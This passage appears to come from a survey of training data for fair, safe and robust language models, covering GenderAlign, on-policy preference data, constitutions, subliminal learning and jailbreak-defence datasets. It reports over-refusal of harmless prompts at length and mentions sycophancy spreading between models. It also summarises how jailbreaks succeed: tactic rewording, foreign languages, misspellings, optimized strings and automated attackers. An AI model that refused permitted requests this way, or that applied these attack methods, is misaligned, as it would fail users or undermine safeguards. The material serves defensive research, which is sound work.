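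| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 1.58 | 27.9% | 2.2 | 0.434 |
| Llama-2-7B | HH | 1.91 | 33.1% | 1.3 | 0.361 |
| Llama-2-7B | GenderAlign | 2.51 | 30.7% | 0.3 | 0.372 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 1.64 | 39.0% | 2.5 | 0.592 |
| Llama-2-13B | HH | 2.01 | 40.4% | 3.3 | 0.686 |
| Llama-2-13B | GenderAlign | 2.35 | 39.2% | 1.7 | 0.546 |

For the ranking, people compared the answers of the three models of each size, and the least biased answer earned three points. A BBQ bias score of 0 means no measured bias, and 100 means every answer follows a stereotype. Winogender measures the correlation between how likely a model is to use a female pronoun for an occupation and the real share of women in that occupation. The table gives the average size of that correlation, so 0 would mean the two are unrelated.

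GenderAlign's impressive rankings may partly reflect how the test was set up. The 836 test questions came from GenderAlign itself. GPT-3.5 wrote them with the same prompt as the training questions, and since each seed text was supposed to yield three dialogues, some test questions may share a seed with training questions. The guidelines also told evaluators to break ties in favor of objective evidence, balance and clear wording, and to treat an informative answer as usually safer than a refusal. These preferences suit GPT-3.5's style. In one published example, someone asks why the man always has to be in control in a relationship. The 13B model trained on HH replies that it doesn't understand the question, while the one trained on GenderAlign gives a well-organized answer suggesting that the idea of male dominance may be rooted in biology and evolutionary psychology.

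The independent tests show smaller gains. BBQ offers three options per question, so guessing would score about 33%. None of the 7B models did better than that, and a model that guesses will have a bias score near zero whatever it has learned. The 13B results are more informative. Training on GenderAlign reduced both bias measures, while training on HH increased them. Zhang and colleagues write that the GenderAlign model was also more accurate on BBQ than the HH model, but in their table it scored 1.2 points lower. GenderAlign probably reduces gender bias a little, at least in the larger model, and the rankings exaggerate the effect.

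### Responses from the target model itself

The 7B model in these experiments and its rejected responses both came from Llama-2-7B tuned on Alpaca, so the rejected responses were practically on-policy. The chosen responses came from a stronger model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this combination for safety data in *More is Less* and found it among the worst available.

They worked with six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All received the same SFT, followed by DPO on the same 10,000 prompts from a public safety dataset. Only the responses differed:

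- **Own responses:** the target model wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.
- **Pooled responses:** 6 or 11 different models wrote the responses, and a reward model again picked the best and the worst.
- **Direct pairing:** the rejected response came from the target model. The chosen one came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the responses that people had preferred in the original dataset.

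Wang and colleagues then measured attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harmfulness score. Models trained on their own responses were the safest, followed by those trained on pooled responses and then those trained on direct pairings. No reward model checked the labels in the simplest direct pairings, which might partly explain their poor results. But the pooled responses went through a reward model and still did worse than the target model's own, so the source of the responses also seems to matter.

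A model trained on GenderAlign can learn a shortcut, which is to tell chosen responses from rejected ones by their writing style. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell to almost zero within a few steps, and even a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses by a wide margin. The models had apparently learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing, which does not help against a harmful request. When the same model writes both responses, style is a much weaker clue to which one was chosen.

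For truthfulness, the same experiments gave the opposite result. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with general prompts, and in their main results GPT-4o's responses led to higher TruthfulQA scores than the models' own responses, with 49% against 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, 50% against 39% for Mistral-7B-v0.3, and 60% against 55% for Qwen2.5-7B. They describe the differences on general tasks as minimal. That is fair for the averages, but hardly for Mistral's 11-point gain. With GPT-4o's responses, Mistral also scored 6 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A target model can usually produce a refusal if sampled often enough, but it may not be able to correct a myth that it has learned as fact. That could explain why the best source differs between the two properties, though nobody has tested this explanation in this setting.

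Even for general helpfulness, on-policy data is not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either their own responses or the ready-made ones in a public dataset, with the same preference model labelling both. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers, corrected for length:

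- Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own responses and to 27.7% with the ready-made ones.
- Zephyr-7B, which had been through SFT but no preference training, rose from 8.1% to only 13.7% with its own responses and to 20.8% with the ready-made ones.
- Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, fell from 5.8% to 4.2% with its own responses and stayed at 6.0% with the others.

After a first round of training on ready-made responses, Zephyr scored 33.3% when its second round used its own responses, but only 23.8% when it used more ready-made ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses, because its own samples cover too little of what people might prefer, and later needs good responses close to what it already writes. Zephyr's results fit this account well, but Phi-2's are weak evidence either way because its score stayed between 4% and 7%. The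 test measures helpfulness, and the right time to switch from ready-made responses to the model's own could well be different for safety or fairness.

*CroCo* (2026) goes further and attributes the advantage of on-policy data to its source rather than its quality. In its multilingual experiments, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. With responses from the smaller aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. But aya-3B may write worse answers than a model three times its size, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of source from that of quality.

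On-policy data contains only what the target model can already produce, which is its clearest limit. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also identifies this constraint. For LLM-jp-4, the developers sampled four responses per prompt and used gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A safety pair needed a best score above 3 out of 5 and a gap of at least 1 point between the best and worst responses. This rule excluded prompts whose four responses were equally safe, which is harmless, but it also excluded prompts whose responses were all unsafe, so this stage of training left out the prompts on which the model always failed. About 1,200 of the 8B model's 154,561 pairs were safety pairs. The larger LLM-jp-4 model needed a separate dataset, because responses that are on-policy for one model are off-policy for another.

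One remedy is to rank outside responses alongside the model's own. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this for a family of small models that run on phones and laptops. The company started with about a million conversations from existing datasets and sampled five responses to each from its own model after SFT. It added the one or two responses already in the dataset, and a jury of language models scored them all. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Ties went to the model's own response, to keep the data close to what the model would write. For prompts with detailed instructions, Liquid AI then revised the chosen response to improve it. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering. Liquid AI reports no comparison with purely on-policy data, so it is only a plausible guess that the outside responses help.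 They can at least provide a good answer to prompts on which all five of the model's own attempts fail.

### Responses guided by written principles

Developers can also guide the model that writes the responses by giving it a list of principles, usually called a constitution. The target model trains only on the resulting responses.

Corrêa and colleagues built the preference data for Tucano 2 using two constitutions, one for ordinary requests and one for harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B wrote all the chosen responses, following the relevant constitution. The rejected responses came from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B for ordinary requests and, for harmful ones, from an "abliterated" copy of the 32B model, whose weights had been edited to remove its tendency to refuse. About 28,000 pairs remained after filtering.

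The half for harmful requests is better designed. Both responses come from nearly the same model, so they should differ mainly in that one refuses and the other complies. An edited model also reliably produces harmful answers, whereas GenderAlign's unaligned model produced a biased answer only half the time. The half for ordinary requests resembles the pairs from which models learned so little in the experiments of Curci and colleagues, because its responses come from a larger and a smaller model in the same family and are labeled by model size. How well either half worked is unknown, because the published tests of Tucano 2 cover knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, coding and long documents, but not safety.

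Anthropic has used constitutions in training since 2023, and in January 2026 it published a new one for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, state that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. They list several Claude models among the authors. In its announcement, Anthropic explains that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data:

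- material that helps it learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- responses in line with the constitution's values
- rankings of possible responses

Claude therefore supplies prompts, demonstrations and preference labels for later versions of itself. This saves a lot of human work, but if Claude misreads a principle, it may make the same mistake when it writes a response and when it ranks one. Another check would have to catch the error before it reached the next version. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution, but the announcement does not specify how much Claude-generated data the company uses, how it filters that data, or what share of the training mix the data makes up.

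Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. The new one explains the reasons behind its principles, because Anthropic believes that models apply a principle better in unfamiliar situations if they understand its purpose. When a model writes the example responses, a rule such as "do not show gender bias", which is roughly what GPT-3.5 received for GenderAlign, leaves the model to decide what counts as bias. Explaining the reasons for the rule gives the model more guidance in cases the developer did not foresee. Anthropic presents the new approach as its current thinking and offers no experiment comparing it with the old one.

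### Labels from a weaker model

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a strong model can become more trustworthy than the weaker model that labels its data. They used two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. The small model learned a classification task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, and the large model trained on those labels. The researchers compared ordinary training for both models, extra training for fairness or robustness in the small model only, and that extra training in both.

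For fairness, the task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income. With ordinary training, the large model was as unfair as the small one. When they penalized the small model for predictions that varied with sex, both models became fairer, so some of the improvement passed to the large model through the labels. But the large model became fairer than the small one only when its training also included the penalty. The improvement reached 3 percentage points, reducing unfairness by up to 60%, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%.

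Robustness to small, deliberate changes in a text was less consistent. With ordinary training, the large model was more robust than the small one. Training only the small model on altered texts raised its accuracy on such texts from 71% to 78%, and the large model also improved but did not overtake it. When both models were trained on altered texts, the large model was more robust, but this result disappeared when a 70-million-parameter model replaced the smallest one. Robustness to changes of style, such as Shakespearean wording, was the only property that was better in the large model than in the small one in all three training setups.

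A developer who relies on a weaker model's labels can therefore expect to pass on part of its fairness or robustness, but should also train the stronger model for that property. The evidence is limited to tiny models and category labels. A written response also carries style and content, so it gives the stronger model much more to copy.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model may copy traits from example responses that a reader can't see in them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it on open models. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes every response that contains anything other than numbers and separators.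 Another copy of the same model, the student, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining responses without the system prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names the teacher's more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers have traced it to the places in the number sequences where the teacher and student models would have produced different digits. When they excluded those digits from training, the effect disappeared.

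Nief and colleagues show that the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Cloud and colleagues had trained their open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ fixed and learns only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices *A* and *B* are much smaller than $W_0$. Their shared dimension *r*, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its strength. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

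The effect also depended on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with Qwen's default system prompt and tested it with none, the rank-32 figure dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. When they told the student in both training and testing that it was ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when they applied the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt.

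They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behavior. That is good news for developers who can afford full fine-tuning, but many purpose-built datasets come from groups that cannot. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, trained their GenderAlign models with a variant of LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remain unexplained. The effect was also usually strongest when training and deployment used the same system prompt, which is common practice.

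Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, which have little to do with prejudice or dishonesty. Blank and colleagues observed sycophancy, which is more relevant to trustworthiness datasets, passing between different model families through ordinary, readable responses. A developer who uses model-written responses therefore has to test the model that wrote them for unwanted traits, as well as check the responses themselves.

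## Data for adversarial robustness

A dataset for adversarial robustness needs harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks as well as real jailbreak prompts, wherever its responses come from. In two of the experiments below, models trained only on harmful prompts became much harder to jailbreak but also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

### The four parts of WildJailbreak

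WildJailbreak is a public dataset of about 262,000 demonstrations. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, built it because the leading developers kept their safety training data private, even when they published their models, and the public datasets contained few realistic jailbreak prompts. Its prompts are either harmful or benign, and either direct (in plain words) or adversarial (framed like a jailbreak). That makes four parts:

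| Part | Examples | Prompt | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harmful | 50,050 | A harmful request in plain words | A refusal |
| Direct benign | 50,050 | A harmless request with alarming words or a sensitive topic | An answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | A direct harmful prompt, reworded as a jailbreak | The refusal from the direct version |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | A direct benign prompt, reworded in the same way | An answer |

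The prompts in both benign parts are harmless but resemble harmful ones. The direct prompts, such as a question about how to eliminate bacteria when preparing raw sushi, resemble harmful prompts in their wording, while the adversarial prompts resemble them in their framing.

GPT-4 wrote the direct harmful prompts for 13 risk categories, starting from five hand-picked examples per category. A filter removed near-duplicates, and a classifier removed prompts that posed no risk. GPT-3.5 then wrote the refusals, instructed to be as helpful as possible while refusing, for example by suggesting a legitimate alternative. GPT-4 also wrote the direct benign prompts, and GPT-3.5 answered them.

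For the adversarial parts, Jiang and colleagues first studied how people word jailbreak prompts in practice. They searched two public logs of chatbot conversations and found 16,854 prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, and GPT-4 extended the list to about 5,700. GPT-4 and an open model, Mixtral-8×7B, then reworded every direct prompt using two to seven of the 500 most common tactics.

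A reworded prompt can lose its harmful intent or drift off topic, so the team used two classifiers, one for risk and one for topic, to remove such cases from the harmful part. For the benign part, the risk classifier kept only prompts it rated low-risk. Existing classifiers made systematic errors on this material, so the team trained its own on about 16,000 prompts, using a label only if four GPT-4 classifiers with different instructions agreed on it. The team also removed some of the harmful prompts with very common openings, because a model might otherwise have learned to treat those openings as a signal to refuse.

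Each adversarial harmful prompt has the same response as its direct version, so the model is trained on the same refusal for both wordings. The adversarial benign prompts needed new responses, which GPT-3.5 generated from the reworded prompts. This is a weakness because GPT-3.5 may refuse a harmless prompt that looks like a jailbreak, and training on that refusal would teach the over-refusal that these benign prompts are meant to prevent.

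### What each part contributes

Jiang and colleagues tested the parts of WildJailbreak by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023 that had only been pretrained. They trained every version on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed refusals after noticing that some examples began by refusing and then complied. They also trained the full version on 50,000 examples from each part of WildJailbreak.

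| Safety data | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, adversarial test | Over-refusal, adversarial test | Attack success, outside jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |

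The direct requests come from HarmBench. The outside jailbreaks are human-written prompts from an earlier collection.

Training on direct prompts protected the model well against direct requests but poorly against jailbreaks, which still succeeded 57.5% of the time. Training on adversarial prompts protected it better against jailbreaks than against direct requests, but the gap was smaller. Training on harmful prompts alone produced the lowest attack success rate on the adversarial test, 0.2%, but the model refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts. When trained on all four parts of the data, it refused 1.6% of them (4 of 250).

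The over-refusal came from training on the adversarial harmful prompts. A version trained only on direct harmful prompts refused 2.0% of the adversarial benign prompts, while one trained only on adversarial harmful prompts refused 54.8%. If jailbreak-like framing always comes with a refusal in the training data, a model can fit the data by refusing everything framed that way. Adding an equal number of benign prompts with the same framing makes this rule wrong half the time, so the model has to consider what the prompt asks for.

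More surprisingly, the benign examples also helped against the outside jailbreaks, where attack success was 36.7% without them and 14.0% with them. A model that reacts to familiar framing will miss attacks framed differently, so learning to look for the request itself may help with both problems. The full mix was probably also larger than the partial ones, which could explain some of the difference.

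Jiang and colleagues conclude that all four parts are indispensable. Their evidence is weakest for the direct benign prompts, because they did not test leaving out that part alone. On XSTest, which uses harmless prompts with alarming words, over-refusal was 8.4% without any safety data, 10.4% after training on direct harmful prompts, and 6.4% after training on direct prompts of both kinds. XSTest also favors this dataset, because many of the direct benign prompts were modeled on XSTest's categories.

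The adversarial test is similarly limited because, although its harmful requests don't appear in the training data, the team reworded them with the same 500 groups of tactics. The 14.0% on outside jailbreaks is therefore a better guide than the 1.7% to how well the model would resist other people's attacks.

A separate experiment varied the amount of safety data, this time with 150,000 general examples. Adding 2,000 safety examples made a large difference. The team averaged two rates, the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely and the share of benign prompts that it answered. Raising this average above 95% took up to 60,000 safety examples, or 29% of the mix. General ability barely declined at full scale. The model's score rose on one test of conversation and fell by just over one percentage point on another.

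### Choosing prompts that the model sometimes gets wrong

Llama-2-7B had no safety training before this experiment, so it had everything to learn. A model that already refuses most jailbreak prompts will learn little from seeing them again. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, use the target model itself to find the prompts that are still worth training on. Their main target was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. The algorithm has seven steps:

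1. Draw 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak at random.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the target model.
3. Have three judge models label every response, and count a response as harmful if at least two of them call it harmful.
4. Compute the harmful rate of each prompt *p*:

$$h(p)=\frac{\text{number of harmful responses to } p}{64}$$

5. Keep a prompt only if its harmful rate is above 0 and below 1.
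6. Pick one of the prompt's safe responses at random as the response to imitate.
7. Sort the prompts from the highest harmful rate to the lowest, fine-tune the model on them in that order, and stop halfway.

Suppose all three judges call 10 of a prompt's 64 responses harmful, two judges call another 6 harmful, and only one judge calls 5 more harmful. The prompt then has 16 harmful responses, so its harmful rate is 16/64, or 0.25. The other 48 responses count as safe, including the 5 that one judge called harmful, and any of the 48 may become the training example.

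Step 5 removes prompts on which the model never fails, because there is nothing to correct, and prompts on which it always fails, because there is no safe response to imitate. Llama-3-8B never failed on 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts and always failed on only 5, which left 2,388. LLM-jp-4's developers had to discard any safety prompt for which all four sampled responses were unsafe. Almost no prompts are lost this way when 64 responses are sampled from a model that already refuses well.

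The prompts in the easier half are of doubtful value. The median harmful rate is about 0.094, or 6 responses out of 64, and 39% of the prompts below it produced exactly one harmful response. A single mistaken verdict could have put such a prompt in the pool. Even if the verdicts are right, chance plays a large part, because a prompt with a true harmful rate of 1% has a 47% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 64 attempts.

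Gupta and colleagues compared the hardest half of the pool with a random half. They also trained versions in which harmful prompts alternated one-to-one with adversarial benign prompts from WildJailbreak. They sampled four responses to each benign prompt from the target model and kept the prompt only if at least one response was not a refusal. This check avoids the problem with GPT-3.5's answers in WildJailbreak.

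| Training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attack success | Over-refusal, adversarial benign prompts | Over-refusal, plain benign prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, 1:1 with benign prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, 1:1 with benign prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

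The first two columns of results use WildJailbreak's test prompts. Training on 1,194 hard prompts cut attack success from 11.5% to 2.1%, but raised over-refusal on adversarial benign prompts from 22.4% to 83.8%. The model also refused about a third of plain harmless requests. To check whether fine-tuning itself caused this, Gupta and colleagues trained another version on the same number of ordinary benign prompts. That version's over-refusal rose to only 32.4% on the adversarial benign prompts and stayed almost unchanged on the plain ones, so most of the increase came from training on the harmful prompts and their refusals.

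Mixing in benign prompts reduced over-refusal to 49.0% but raised attack success to 5.1%. In this mix, using the hardest half instead of the random half prevented about 3 more successful attacks but caused 19 more needless refusals per hundred prompts of each kind. Without the benign prompts, the choice of half made little difference. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same trade-off in the mixed versions, with 3.4% attack success and 66.2% over-refusal for the hardest half, compared with 6.8% and 52.4% for the random half.

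Gupta and colleagues write that scores on all three of their safety tests stayed well below the original model's after mixing. Their figures for the 8B model contradict this on one test, drawn from the WildGuardMix dataset, where the attack success rate was 3.2% for the original model, 2.9% for the hardest half with benign prompts and 4.4% for the random half.

It is also unclear how much sampling 64 responses per prompt helps. The procedure generates 320,000 responses and 960,000 verdicts to select 1,194 training examples. The random half came from the same pool of prompts that had passed step 5, so the comparison measures only the benefit of sorting that pool. A version trained on random, unfiltered WildJailbreak prompts would have shown how much building the pool helped. The same three judges also scored the safety tests, so any systematic error they share would affect both the training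 data and the results.

### The ratio of harmful to benign prompts

Each experiment used equal numbers of adversarial harmful and adversarial benign prompts, yet over-refusal ended up at 1.6% in one and 49.0% in the other, so the ratio alone does not determine the outcome. Llama-2-7B did not tend to refuse before this training, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused 22.4% of the adversarial benign prompts. Llama-2-7B was trained on 50,000 adversarial benign prompts and 300,000 general examples, while Llama-3-8B was trained on about 1,200 adversarial benign prompts and no general data. The experiments also used different judge models to identify refusals.

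Ordinary harmless prompts are a poor substitute for adversarial benign prompts, which are harmless but framed like jailbreaks. The version of Llama-2-7B that refused 54.4% of adversarial benign prompts had trained on 300,000 general examples, none of which contained refusals. These examples kept the model useful for normal requests but did not teach it to distinguish adversarial benign prompts from harmful ones. Gupta and colleagues included adversarial benign prompts in their mix for the same reason.

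Neither study tried ratios between no look-alikes and equal numbers, so the best ratio remains unknown. It probably depends on how cautious the model is to begin with. A developer could measure over-refusal first and add more look-alikes if the model refuses too often. An overall over-refusal rate can still hide differences between prompts that mention different demographic groups.

### Direct and reworded versions of the same request

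Models often refuse a direct request but answer a reworded version of it. Consistency training joins the two requests in a consistency pair and uses the model's own response to the direct request as the training response for the reworded one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, produced several reworded versions of each, and had the target model respond to all of them. They kept a pair only if the model had refused the direct request and answered the reworded one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the model refused.

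The filter is essential because the method copies whatever the model does with the direct request. If the model answers that request harmfully, training will make it consistently harmful. The method's advantage is that nobody has to write or store refusals. When a developer changes its policy on what to refuse, it can regenerate the responses from a model that follows the new policy, whereas an old dataset would keep training models on the old policy.

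The same pairs can also serve in other ways, and Irpan and colleagues compared several on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, adversarial benign prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 1.9% |
| SFT on its own responses to the direct requests | 2.9% | 26.9% |
| DPO, with its responses to the reworded requests as the rejected ones | 3.5% | 36.2% |
| SFT on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 12.5% |
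| Matching its internal activations on the two prompts | 52.2% | 4.8% |

Attack success here is for reworded requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. The benign prompts come from WildJailbreak.

The methods that stopped the most attacks also refused the most harmless prompts, so the table does not show that any of them is better overall. None of these versions was trained on benign look-alikes, because Irpan and colleagues wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding such data would deal with the over-refusal, though the results for Llama-3-8B suggest that it would help but might not fully solve the problem. The selection rule also contributed to the over-refusal, since some training settings gave smaller gains in safety with fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

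Consistency pairs also reduce sycophancy. The direct version is a plain multiple-choice question, and the reworded version adds that the user favors a wrong answer. After SFT on such pairs, Gemma 3 27B resisted the suggestion on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on the plain questions did not fall.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, remove the stored response altogether, so that the dataset contains only pairs of prompts. The model in training sees the reworded request and writes a response *y*. A frozen copy of the original model sees the direct request and scores the same response token by token. The training signal for token *t* is

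$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\ \text{reworded})-\log \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},\ \text{direct})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives the next word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, while the frozen copy, which has seen only the direct request, gives it 0.01. Then δ is log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, and training makes that word less likely. Because the model writes new responses throughout training, it gets corrections for mistakes that it is making at that point.

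Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 HarmBench requests, each with one jailbreak version. Against ready-made jailbreaks for 100 other requests, this method and SFT on fixed responses worked about equally well. The researchers then trained an attacking model against each defended model separately and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. On 83 requests that the attacker had not practiced on, it succeeded at least once for 94% to 100% of them against the original models. The results for the defended models were:

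| Target model | Attack success, fixed responses | Attack success, new responses | MATH-500 score: original → fixed / new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.9% | 0.0% | 89.2% → 87.6% / 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% → 57.4% / 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% → 6.8% / 88.4% |

The last column gives scores on a mathematics test. With fixed responses, gpt-oss-20b resisted every attack but could barely do mathematics any more, so its perfect safety score means little. The new method avoided this severe loss of mathematical ability in gpt-oss-20b. But "minimal capability degradation" understates the loss for Qwen3-8B, which dropped more than 20 points with either method.

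The comparison with fixed responses is also not entirely fair, because the fixed-response models in the jailbreak experiments were trained with a learning rate ten times as high, which can damage a model regardless of its data. Fixed responses do not have to cause such losses. Irpan and colleagues used them, and Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher on a broad knowledge test after its jailbreak training (82.7%) than before (81.4%). The advantage under a determined attacker may well be real, but an experiment with matched settings would be better evidence for it.

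### Safety reasoning before the answer

Demonstrations can also include the reasoning that should lead to a refusal. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses responses that start with a short analysis, which summarizes what the user wants and states whether the request falls into any of eight categories of harm and why. The refusal or answer follows. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so it decides whether to refuse after restating the request in plain words. This in effect turns a reworded request into a direct one, which models are better at refusing.

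The harmful half of the data began with 4,994 short requests on 48 topics. GPT-4o-mini reworded them by changing their style or adding context. It also wrote the analyses, and a later check removed any that were inaccurate or empty. The benign half came from Dolly-15k, a public set of everyday instructions. These examples start with the same kind of analysis, followed by the target model's own answer. If only the harmful examples had included an analysis, the model could have learned that an analysis always ends in a refusal.

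Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on this data and tested them against 26 types of attack. Most success rates were close to zero, even in versions that lacked one of the ingredients. The differences are clearest for harmful requests in languages that had no part in the training data. These are the results for Llama:

| Training data | Attack success, Malayalam | Attack success, Tamil | Attack success, Marathi | School mathematics |
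| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38% | 34% | 22% | 86% |
| Full dataset | 3% | 2% | 5% | 85% |
| Without reasoning | 25% | 23% | 12% | 85% |
| Without reworded requests | 11% | 6% | 1% | 82% |
| Without benign examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For these languages, the reasoning contributed more than the reworded requests. This may be because the model understands the request in Tamil but has learned to refuse it only in English, and summarizing the user's intent helps it apply the refusal it learned in English. Without benign examples, the model apparently learned to refuse every prompt, including arithmetic problems.

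Other parts of the test are less convincing. The examples that guided GPT-4o-mini's rewording came from SorryBench, a safety benchmark that also supplied many of the attack types in the test, so low success rates for those types may reflect familiarity with their style. The main experiments measured mathematics and general knowledge but not refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Everyday instructions did not prevent such refusals in Llama-2-7B and may not have prevented them here.

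Reasoning also lengthens every response, including responses to harmless requests. This matters less for models that already reason before answering. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method applies a similar idea to large reasoning models such as o1.

### Training on altered text

The older approach to robustness deals with small changes to the input. A developer takes an example with a known answer, replaces or misspells some of the words, and trains the model to give the same answer to the altered version. If there is no known answer, the developer can use the model's own prediction for the original text. Researchers had applied this idea to language by 2020, and consistency training grew out of this work. Pawelczyk and colleagues also made their tiny models more robust by training them on altered texts.

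For chatbots, this kind of training has given uneven protection. Yang and colleagues report results for R2D2, a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples. An attack that adds automatically optimized strings of characters succeeded 89% of the time against the standard model and 8% against R2D2. Misspelled requests succeeded 43% of the time against the standard model and 24% against R2D2. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 70% of the time against the standard model and 60% against R2D2.

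Misspelled harmful requests never got a harmful answer from the Mistral model with safety reasoning, although its training data had no dedicated set of misspelled text. A developer may therefore not need separate examples for every way of altering words, at least for refusals. These tests count only harmful answers, so they do not measure whether a model still correctly answers harmless questions with altered wording.

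### Attacks unlike the training data

New attacks tend to succeed because safety data is much narrower than pretraining data. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, point out that safety data is usually smaller, less varied and mostly in English, while the model can understand many other languages and formats. To study what happens inside a model, they trained a small one on an artificial language in which each prompt combines an operation with an object. Whether a prompt is harmful depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but harmful with "bomb".

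Safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts in the model's activations, and Jain and colleagues found a similar separation in Llama models. Jailbreak prompts in the artificial language produced activations close to those of harmless prompts, so the model processed them as if they were harmless. The training had taught the model to recognize certain harmful prompts and left its behavior on other prompts largely unchanged.

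A model trained to resist known attacks can remain vulnerable to other kinds. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried to stop GPT-3.5 from giving one kind of dangerous help. They fine-tuned three versions of the model on 3,725 known attacks mixed with ordinary data. None of 321 existing jailbreaks worked on these versions, and neither did an automated attack similar to those in the training data. A different kind of attack, which the researchers found by hand, succeeded in 1, 5 and 6 out of 10 attempts on the three versions.

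The version with the smallest share of attack data, 11%, failed once, and the version with the largest, 16%, failed six times. Ten attempts per version are too few to conclude that more attack data made the models more vulnerable, but there is no sign that it helped against the unfamiliar attack. More attack data did make the models refuse harmless requests more often.

To find such gaps before attackers do, a developer has to keep whole types of attack out of the training data and test on those. Testing on new requests reworded with familiar tactics, as in WildJailbreak's own test, makes a model look more robust than it is. Irpan and colleagues included some unseen types of attack in their tests but averaged the results with those for familiar types, so their 2.9% figure does not show how well Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the unseen ones.

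## Balancing demographic groups in fairness data

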